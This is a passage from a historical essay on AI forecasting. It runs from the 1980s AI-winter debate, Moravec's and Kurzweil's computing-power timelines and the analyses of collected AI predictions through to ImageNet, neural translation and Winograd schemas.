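Researchers who remembered the 1970s were uneasy about the boom. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel on whether expectations were too high. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI*. McDermott described a worst case for 1989, which he thought unlikely. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its self-driving vehicles didn't work, the Fifth Generation would achieve nothing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said that some people already called this the "AI Winter".

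Ron Ohlander, who represented the Pentagon's research agency, expected government money to continue, since funding is hard to start but tends to last once started. Schank was more worried about large companies. Many had staffed their AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject, and he expected disappointed company presidents to complain to senior Pentagon officials.

Events were closer to McDermott's worst case than to Ohlander's expectation. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. The panel's predictions about the field's finances were more accurate than its members' earlier predictions about research. Schank, for example, recalled telling a colleague ten years earlier that he could solve his current research problems in ten years. "It's been ten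 years. I haven't done them," he said, and added that he might not manage it in fifty.

### Why so few dates survive

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products rather than human-level machine intelligence. The forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. None of the three has much to do with expert systems.

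Some customers did expect more, and the Fifth Generation's promise of intelligent computers wasn't narrow either. Schank told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that these programs already contained everything a person knows and were "just like a person". The researchers on the panel were trying to correct buyers like him. Muehlhauser seems right about the researchers, though less so about the people paying them.

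The count of three is weaker evidence, because it depends on where the collectors looked. Muehlhauser came across several suitable forecasts that the collection lacked. The scientists who told James Lighthill in 1972 that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000 also gave a date. The collection does suggest that few researchers were willing to publish a date after the failures of the 1960s, but it can't show what they privately expected.

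### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec and Waltz based their forecasts on computing power. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extrapolated the trend in computing power to find the year when a machine would match it. This method was more explicit than anything Simon and Minsky had offered, so anyone who disagreed with a forecast could say which number they thought was wrong.

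In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled how he came to the method. In the early 1970s he was programming a computer to judge distance from pairs of pictures, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. He concluded that a machine would need vastly more computing power to do everything else a nervous system does. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

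In 1974 Moravec compared the switching of nerve cells with that of computer circuits, and estimated that the brain performs about a trillion operations a second. The computers available to AI researchers performed a million. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could close the gap in about ten years by connecting a million single-chip computers. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suggested that machines could reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

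For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec replaced the count of switches with a comparison between the retina and robot vision. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out a revised version, which has four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image. One image therefore takes about a million detections.
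2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it computes at the same rate for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

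In the 1988 version, Moravec used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This gave ten trillion operations a second, which *The Universal Robot* describes as the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers.

The scaling in the fourth step is the weakest part of the calculation. Moravec's 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by that ratio would give one trillion instructions a second, a tenth of his 1988 estimate and a hundredth of his 1998 one. The calculation also doesn't show that the parts of the brain used for planning or language do as much computing for their size as the retina does.

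Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, which would have taken an ordinary computer about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equally good, the estimate would be right if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible but had no independent measurement of it. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining only about 8 million positions a second. By the same reasoning, Kramnik was using less than a seven-hundredth of his brainpower. More likely, programmers had found better ways to play chess, so the computing power needed for a skill depends on the program.

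### Turning the estimate into a date

Let *B* be the brain's computing power and *C* the power of an affordable computer in year *t*. If computers at that price double in power every *d* years, they will match the brain's power in year *t* + *d* × log₂(*B*/*C*), where the logarithm is the number of doublings needed.

AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS available. To reach 100 million MIPS, computers had to become 200,000 times as powerful, which takes 17.6 doublings. If computing power doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, computers would reach that level in about 2016. If it doubled every 18 months, the rate he gave for the 1980s, they would reach it in 2024, and if it doubled every two years, the rate he gave for earlier decades, in 2033. He predicted that home computers would have the hardware before 2030.

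Because the calculation assumes that computing power keeps doubling, a large error in estimating how much the brain needs changes the date fairly little. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date is about five years later (3.3 doublings of 18 months each). Moravec's own estimate rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but his date for a personal computer to match it stayed at about 2030 because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had expected. He gave the same date in 2004, so his horizon for the hardware had shrunk from about 42 years in 1988 to 26.

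He allowed more time for the robots themselves. At the end of 1999 he predicted four generations of "universal robots", with minds comparable to a lizard's, a mouse's, a monkey's and a person's. Robots the size of people would reach lizard level by 2010, with 5,000 MIPS, and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. The mouse-level generation, with 100,000 MIPS, would learn from rewards and penalties, and the monkey-level generation, with five million MIPS, would rehearse tasks in simulation. Robots would match human intellect by 2040. If the generations are evenly spaced, the mouse-level generation was due in about 2020 and the monkey-level generation is due in about 2030.

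### Waltz, Vinge and Kurzweil

Other forecasters used computing power in varying detail. Armstrong and Sotala name Waltz's 1988 paper as one of the few forecasts that used better methods, such as breaking the problem into parts or building a model. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom compared several estimates of the brain's processing power and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

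In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a bolder forecast, that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". He knew that AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for decades, so he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people generally, though his wider range runs to 2030. His defenders could also argue that he predicted only the "means", and that suitable hardware existed by 2023 and only the program was missing.

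Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted human-level machines by 2029, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 20,000 trillion calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's 1998 estimate, but computing power would need fewer than eight extra doublings to make up the difference. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019, ten years before machines would pass the Turing test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. The bet's rules, which give each judge two hours with each candidate, make it much easier to settle than the prediction alone.

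Kurzweil also made many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements to test his accuracy. Nine volunteers judged the statements in random order, counting anything that had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". Excluding the rest, which the volunteers couldn't classify, he was right about 48% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think this is impressive, because many of the statements were specific. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned scored him much higher, at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of steadily improving computers deserves more trust than his personal judgement, since he didn't learn much from his mistakes. Most of his predictions for 2009 also needed only ten years of progress in existing technology, so they are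 weaker evidence of whether a machine will match a person in 2029.

### The hardware arrived and the robots didn't

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Due date | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1974 | A trillion operations a second, given an Apollo-scale project | About 1984 | Nobody started the project |
| Moravec | 1978 | Machines with human equivalence, "perhaps" | The 1980s | Had not happened |
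| Moravec | 1988 | Ten trillion operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec | 1988 | The same power for $1,000 | 2030 | Met early, by graphics cards |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed on an ordinary reading |
| Moravec | 1998 | 100 trillion instructions a second in a home computer | Before 2030 | Roughly met, by graphics cards |
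| Kurzweil | 1999 | 20,000 trillion calculations a second for $1,000 | 2019 | Missed by a factor of more than 1,000 |
| Moravec | 1999 | Lizard-level robots for household chores | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1999 | Mouse-level robots that learn | About 2020 | Missed as a product |
| Moravec | 1999 | Monkey-level robots | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level robots | 2040 | Not yet due |
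| Kurzweil | 1999 and 2005 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |

Moravec's predictions about hardware have held up well. In 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card that sold for $699 in 2017, was rated at about 11 trillion. Its RTX 4090, which sold for $1,599 in 2022, was rated at about 83 trillion. The 4090's price is less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though it doesn't include the rest of the computer.

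Graphics cards reach these speeds only when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once. A desktop processor with sixteen cores, each completing 20 billion instructions a second, reaches 320,000 MIPS, about a three-hundredth of Moravec's figure for the brain. But it seems fair to count graphics cards, because detecting edges in a million patches of an image is the kind of repetitive work that suits them.

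Robots have done much worse. An ordinary desktop computer had well over 5,000 MIPS by 2010, but nobody sold a robot that could dust and take out the rubbish as well as vacuum. People could buy one that only vacuumed. By 2020 computers were again powerful enough, and laboratories had robots that learned from rewards, but no company sold one that could learn household chores in general.

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview of Moravec's book, opens with the premise that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". Moravec supported this premise with thirty years of robot vision. Programs with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, those with 10 MIPS could follow more complex patches of grey, and those with 100 MIPS could follow a road. He also used the premise to explain why earlier forecasts had failed. Computers became a hundred thousand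 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess programs, which did reach the top level of play, were an exception because computer companies lent their best machines to run them.

This is good evidence that too little computing power can prevent a machine from doing something, but much weaker evidence that enough power will make it succeed, since programmers also had to write each of those vision programs. In 1999 Moravec said it would count against his premise if robots still lacked some skills after computers had enough power to match the whole brain. Supercomputers passed his estimate in the 2000s, and the robots of 2010 and 2020 still couldn't do the chores he had expected from robots with roughly a lizard's abilities. His premise failed that test for physical skills, at least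 over the period he had in mind.

### Effort and ideas

Armstrong and Sotala explain the gap between computing power and ability by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, and their main example is the steady improvement of computer chips. People can predict grind fairly well because delays and lucky breaks average out over many engineers. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859, because nobody can say how long it will take to find the missing idea.

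Armstrong and Sotala call forecasts based on computing power "Moore's law hence AI", after the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Such forecasts predict progress that comes from sustained effort. Armstrong and Sotala accept them only if the forecaster has shown that no new ideas are needed, and find that this step is often missing. They consider the plan to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer one of the few exceptions, because it requires enormous effort but doesn't require anyone to discover how thinking works.

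Moravec and McCarthy had also disagreed in the 1970s about how much progress depended on computing power. McCarthy was waiting for new ideas, and if he was right, the price of computing was almost irrelevant to the date. Moravec thought powerful computers would help researchers find those ideas, and in 1974 he described his proposed machine as a platform on which to evolve the programs. Both men were partly wrong, because the machines of the 1970s were far too slow for the methods that later worked, and faster machines didn't produce useful household robots on schedule.

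The success of machine learning supports Moravec more than Armstrong and Sotala could have known in 2012. If a program can learn from examples, its designers don't need a separate insight for every skill, and more computing power lets it learn from more examples. Moravec had observed in 1998 that programs using about 100 MIPS had so many adjustable settings that learning set them better than "overburdened programmers" could. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. He expected large computers to do the training, after which anyone could copy the result into cheap robots.

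He didn't follow that thought through. In the same paper he argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when human labor was so cheap, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines. But if a company can copy a trained program millions of times, it may be worth spending far more than $20 million to train it once. Companies later did so, and the price of a home computer was therefore a poor guide to when they would start spending that much.

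In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton made this reply in general terms. He argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that simpler methods of search and learning had outperformed those programs once computers were fast enough. His examples were chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this account, critics of Moravec's method were right to ask for the missing ideas but overestimated how many there were, because a few general ideas about learning were enough for a wide range of skills.

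Computing power doesn't determine when machines will match human ability. A machine running at Moravec's figure of 100 trillion operations a second would perform about 10²³ operations in thirty years. OpenAI used about three times that many to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 wrote fluent prose, but it couldn't do every job a person can, and its training didn't include moving a hand.

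## 2012–2016: what the collected forecasts show

People still quote Simon's forecast because it was so wrong, so we can't judge forecasters in general by it. Testing the joke that human-level machines are always twenty years away takes a large collection of forecasts, including unremarkable ones. The Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for such a collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950.

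Many predictions about AI have no date. Some are conditional, such as the economist Robin Hanson's claim that human-level machines would cause mass unemployment if they were easy to copy and cheap to run. Others say only that such machines are impossible. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level machine intelligence. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, and he and Sotala then analysed them in 2012.

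### The 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the forecasts to experts and 33 to non-experts. Of the expert forecasts, 21 (34%) had horizons of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert forecasts. Together, these made up 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%). Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range. The other 61 forecasts varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common, and seven forecasts were for dates after 2100.

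The predicted dates are so far apart that most of them must be wrong, whenever the machine arrives. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this from research on when experts judge well. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks where they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but somebody who predicts a human-level machine for 2040 may wait decades and will have only one such event to learn from.

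Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012, and most of those dated from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. They had put human-level machines about as many years ahead as the other forecasts did, so Armstrong and Sotala thought that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors. That doesn't follow, because whether a forecast is right also depends on when it was made. If a human-level machine arrives in 2030, a forecast of "twenty years" would have been wrong in 1960 but right in 2010.

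### The misread column

The 2012 paper reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. By June 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had found that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet. The public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, but it had one for how the forecaster had arrived at the date, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The number of forecasts labelled "expert authority" was 62, the same as the number of supposed experts, and Sotala suggested that the mistake came from reading this label to mean that the forecaster was an expert.

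The "expert" label seems to have meant that a forecast relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. The experts included Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, but not Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general AI. Five people, including I. J. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had made several forecasts and hadn't always relied on authority. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong mentions that he was among the non-experts himself, for a 2007 forecast of human-level AI in 2207 that he no longer stood by.

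The comparison is roughly between forecasts with and without stated reasons, so it can't show whether expertise helps. The dates in the two groups were similar. AI Impacts didn't find that surprising, since Kurzweil names much the same date whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware.

The mistake doesn't change the combined figure of 34 forecasts out of 95. Armstrong replaced the failed comparison with one that sorted the forecasters by occupation, using AI Impacts' groups. The table gives his results and the median dates AI Impacts calculated for the same groups.

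| Group | Horizon of 10–25 years | Horizon over 75 years | Median date in forecasts before 2000 | Median date in forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | No forecasts | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2036 | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2024 | 2042 |

These groups are small. The percentages fit 13 AGI researchers, 22 other AI researchers, 15 futurists and 8 others, or 58 forecasts in all. At those sizes, the 13% in the "others" row is one forecast. If two of the AGI researchers had named later dates, that group's share would have been 38% instead of 54%.

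Forecasters seem to favour horizons of 10 to 25 years, which make up 36% of the forecasts. If forecasts simply thinned out with distance, with half falling within 30 years (the median horizon in AI Impacts' data), half of the rest within the next 30, and so on, about 23% would fall in that range. But the range is wider than the 2012 paper's 16 to 25 years and still contains well under half of the forecasts, so the clustering is looser than it first looked.

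AGI researchers and futurists account for most of the cluster. Among other AI researchers, the share whose predictions fall in it is close to the 23% that the simple model gives, and almost as many named dates over 75 years away. The joke is therefore a poor description of AI researchers in general, who are its usual target.

In forecasts made since 2000, AGI researchers' median date for human-level AI is 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 online guide to Bostrom's book, offers two explanations, though the dates alone don't show which is right. People who expect quick success may be more likely to work on AGI, or people who work on AGI may have a better idea of how promising it is.

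### Six early optimists

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection with 65 forecasts. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results recorded as single forecasts, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added some forecasts the collectors had missed. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030.

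AI Impacts also interpreted the wording of predictions differently. Under Armstrong's method, "in about 100 years" means a century, but "within about 100 years" might count as a range, with a midpoint of fifty years. AI Impacts doubted that people who use these two phrases disagree by fifty years. It recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that the machine would more likely than not exist, so both phrases give a century. This method can produce dates that are too late, since a statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as a prediction of 3000. The change in method moved the median to 2037.

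Forecasts made before and after 2000 put human-level machines about equally far in the future. The share of forecasters who expected them within any given number of years differed between the two periods by at most about 15 percentage points, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so this comparison covers much less history than the collection's dates suggest.

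All six forecasts from before 1980 have horizons shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. The founders therefore seem to have been more optimistic than later forecasters.

That calculation treats the six forecasts as independent, though several of the founders knew one another and drew their confidence from the same few programs. The result also depends heavily on which forecasts are included. Turing's 1950 forecast looked fifty years ahead, so it can't be one of the six. If it were added, six of the seven forecasts would fall below the median, and the probability of at least six out of seven doing so is 8 in 128, or 6.3%. Turing's forecast could arguably be left out, because he was predicting success in a five-minute conversation. But in Donald Michie's 1972 survey, almost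 three-quarters of respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, which is another reason to doubt that the six forecasts represented the whole field.

### Just before the forecaster dies

Many people also suspect that forecasters choose a date near the end of their own lives, when a superhuman machine might still arrive in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

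Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 (22%) named a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each person's expected death, about nine would have been that close.

AI Impacts also tested the idea by comparing forecasters' ages with their horizons, the number of years until they expected machines to match human ability. If everybody expected to live to 80 and predicted such machines for that birthday, a 30-year-old would give a horizon of 50 years and a 60-year-old a horizon of 20, so age and horizon would have a correlation of −1. In the cleaned collection the correlation is −0.017, which is practically zero.

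This is good evidence against the strict version of the law. A looser version, in which people like to predict that they will live to see the machine, is harder to rule out. A 30-year-old who says "twenty years" fits the looser version but not the strict one, because the predicted date falls decades outside Armstrong and Sotala's window. However, older forecasters did not give shorter horizons than younger ones, which suggests that the wish to see the machine did not have much influence on the forecasts.

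### Who gets into the collection

The sceptics of the 1960s may have had less reason than the optimists to publish a date. The same bias could affect the whole collection, since few people write a book to predict a century without major advances.

Surveys offer a partial check on published forecasts, because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared seven survey results with public statements by similar kinds of people and concluded that surveys give dates roughly a decade later. The individual results varied, with three surveys giving dates 7, 11 and 23 years later, one giving a date two years earlier, and three falling within the range of the matching statements. Some people were in both sets of data. Published forecasts do seem biased towards early dates, but "a decade" is a rough guess at the size of the bias.

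Surveys also have a selection problem, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. When Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed the hundred most-cited living AI researchers, they pressed a random sample of 17 who hadn't replied. Two of them answered, and both gave earlier dates than the average respondent. Two answers are too few to show much, but they don't suggest that sceptics were less likely to reply.

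Forecasts may depend more on how the question is worded than on who answers it. Hanson asked researchers how far their own part of AI had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human ability. Most said 10% or less. At a steady pace, 10% in twenty years means about 200 years for the whole distance. The other surveys of the time asked for a date, and their medians mostly fell between 2040 and 2050. Hanson's sample is weak because he questioned whichever researchers he happened to meet. But the gap is so large that many researchers probably didn't base their dates on any estimate of how fast their own field was moving.

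The collection also comes from a small social world. Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, sorted the 65 forecasts in the cleaned version by source. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 were by a close group of futurists who formed in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists about radical future technology. A further 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, who writes about such technology, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, which looks like a slip for 19, because the three named groups total 46, or 71% of 65, and he says they cover "about 70%" of the collection.

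MIRI's connections may explain some of this. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was active on one of those mailing lists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in other fields, such as machine-learning research, would have found a rather different set of forecasts.

People in the same circles also read one another's predictions. Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates were well known by 2000, so a forecaster who named 2030 in 2010 may have been repeating them. If so, the 65 forecasts represent far fewer than 65 independent opinions. More than a third of them come from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, so much of what the collection shows about the years since 2000 reflects opinion in those two years.

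The collected forecasts also differ in what they count as matching human ability. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that some forecasters required consciousness, while others would accept software that does a job more cheaply than a human. She still expected the forecasts to be somewhat informative, and thought the complaint that people are biased towards twenty years was weak. She was more worried about the unclear definitions and her impression that most forecasters had relied on gut feeling.

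### Has the date receded?

If Bostrom was right that the expected date has receded by a year every year since the 1940s, later forecasts should have horizons no shorter than earlier ones. In the cleaned collection, the correlation between a forecast's year and its horizon is 0.13, so later forecasts had, if anything, slightly longer horizons. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) used a chart combining the individual forecasts with surveys to judge by eye that the median date had receded by about a year every year and had stayed 10 to 50 years away.

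On average, then, Bostrom is right that the wait hasn't become shorter, although the typical wait in the collection is closer to thirty years than to twenty. The collection has no forecasts from the 1940s and hardly any from the 1970s and 1980s, so a reader can compare the founders' dates with those from the 1990s and later but can't confirm that the predicted date moved steadily.

The data also can't explain why the predicted wait stayed so long. Bostrom thought that a twenty-year horizon suited forecasters' interests. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, one participant noted that bank economists have similar incentives but rarely forecast more than five years ahead. Another worried that people could invent a motive to fit any dates forecasters chose. Muehlhauser suggested an explanation that doesn't require a motive. People with no idea when a technology will arrive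 may settle on 10 to 50 years, because a shorter wait would imply that somebody already knew how to build it, and a longer one feels overconfident. He proposed checking whether old forecasts of space flight and quantum computers fell in the same range. If they did, the range would be a habit of forecasters in general and would reveal little about AI.

The average also combines two groups whose forecasts followed very different patterns. Among AI researchers outside AGI, the median predicted date was 1988 in forecasts made before 2000 and 2051 in later ones. Most of the early forecasts seem to date from the 1960s and many of the later ones from around 2010, so the median moved 63 years later over a span of perhaps 45 years. That is faster than Bostrom's rate, as one would expect if researchers had learned that the problem was harder than the founders thought.

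The futurists' median date barely moved, from 2031 in eight forecasts made before 2000 to 2030 in six later ones. The samples are small, but they are consistent with Kurzweil keeping his date of 2029 from one book to the next. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that futurists still often predicted human-level machines a couple of decades away. By then 2030 was only 16 years away, down from about 35 in the mid-1990s.

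## 2012–2026: machines learn to see and to use language

In 2012, the year Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 forecasts, a neural network won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. It learned to recognise objects without anyone stating the rules that hand-written programs needed. About ten years later, similar programs could translate, hold a conversation and write essays.

### Learning a rule that nobody wrote

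A neural network's parameters determine how much each input counts towards the answer. To train the network, a programmer runs an example through it, compares its answer with the right one, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with many more examples.

The chess robot's problem with brightness is a small example of this. A white knight in shadow measured 90, and a black bishop under a lamp measured 140. Suppose the program also measures the board beside each piece, and gets 60 next to the knight and 200 next to the bishop. It calculates a score, *a* × (brightness of the piece) + *b* × (brightness of the board), and labels the piece white if the score is above zero. After a mistake, if the score was too low, it adds 0.005 times the piece's brightness to *a* and 0.005 times the board's brightness to *b*. If the score was too high, it subtracts those amounts.

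| | *a* | *b* | Knight's score | Bishop's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 90 (white, right) | 140 (white, wrong) |
| After correcting for the bishop | 0.3 | −1 | −33 (black, wrong) | −158 (black, right) |
| After correcting for the knight | 0.75 | −0.7 | 25.5 (white, right) | −35 (black, right) |

After two corrections, the program labels a piece white if it is bright compared with the board around it. It learned this sensible rule without anyone programming it in.

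Here the programmer still had to think of measuring the board. A deep network starts from the raw pixels, and training also determines what its early layers measure. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates how much the error *E* would change if each parameter *w* changed slightly. Training then replaces *w* with *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step, so every parameter moves in the direction that reduces the error. The people who label the pictures only have to recognise a cup, not explain how they do it, which avoids the difficulty Polanyi described.

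### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million pictures, sorted into over 20,000 categories by people recruited online. From 2010 researchers held a yearly competition using about 1.2 million of the pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could suggest five categories for each test picture, and was counted as wrong only if none of them was right. The first winner, which didn't use deep learning, was wrong 28.2% of the time, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

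In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with 60 million parameters in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) notes that the 15.3% figure is for a version also trained on the wider ImageNet collection, which probably explains why some accounts give 16.4%. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. The team also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, which multiplied the number of examples by 2,048.

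Few vision researchers had expected this to work. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, the Toronto team recalled that a leading conference had rejected a neural-network paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers assumed that showing a network pictures and the names of objects would never be enough. Backpropagation had been around since the 1980s, but it had worked poorly on networks with many layers, and many people concluded that such networks were too difficult to train. The team later concluded that the networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power.

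That supports Moravec's view that slow computers were holding the field back. But his calculation did not account for data. The network also needed a million labelled pictures, which would have been very hard to collect before people put large numbers of photographs on the internet.

The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the task. People often describe the results from 2015 onwards as superhuman, because *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) put human error at 5.1%. That figure comes from one annotator, and a second, who labelled fewer pictures, was wrong 12.0% of the time.

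*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first error rate below the human figure, at 4.94%. The human figure came from one person who had labelled 1,500 pictures, so the gap amounts to two or three pictures and could easily be due to chance. The researchers cautioned that their result didn't show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. By 2017 the gap was too large to attribute to chance, at least when machines were compared with the better of the two annotators.

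People made most of their mistakes by confusing similar categories, such as the competition's 120 kinds of dog, or by overlooking categories they didn't know were on the list. So the machines overtook people partly on specialist knowledge that adults also find hard. The programs' ability to name ordinary objects, such as cups and chairs, is stronger evidence against Moravec's paradox, because toddlers recognise these objects and hand-written programs had failed to.

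The task also required programs only to identify what was in a picture. A robot reaching for a chess knight has to work out how far away it is, which way its surfaces face and what is hidden behind the rook. A program could win the competition without working out any of that.

### Translation without an encyclopaedia

Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, show how successive methods of translation would handle one ambiguous example: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based program such as SYSTRAN, in use since the 1960s, analysed one sentence at a time, so it might well have translated "duck" as the bird. Statistical programs counted how human translators had handled similar phrases. If "football" was nearby, such a program might give the verb a probability of 0.9 and the noun 0.1.

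Counting neighbouring words doesn't help with Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", because word order matters there. Neural translation, which the main online services adopted from about 2016, can take that order into account. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers and recalculates the list according to the rest of the text.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, this recalculation is a weighted average. The network scores how relevant every other word is and turns the scores into weights. If, for "pen", it scored "box" 3, "John" 1 and "the" 0, the weights would be proportional to e³, e¹ and e⁰, or about 84%, 11% and 4%. The scores depend on parameters that the network learns in training.

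A large language model is a very large network of this kind that has learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Predicting how a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase will end is easier if the network has learned something about sizes. Nobody had to write Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopaedia for machines, because people had already written far more than that for one another. Ordinary writing leaves out the common knowledge that Lenat's staff typed in, but it is consistent with that knowledge. For example, hardly any of the billions of pages people have written describe dead people going shopping.

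### How the ambiguous sentences fell

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on a sentence in Terry Winograd's thesis. A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and asks what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer. Guessing gets about half the questions right, and people should get nearly all of them. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) suggested using such pairs to test translation programs, since many languages have to choose between pronouns where English uses only "it". In French, for instance, "it" becomes *il* for the trophy and *elle* for the suitcase.

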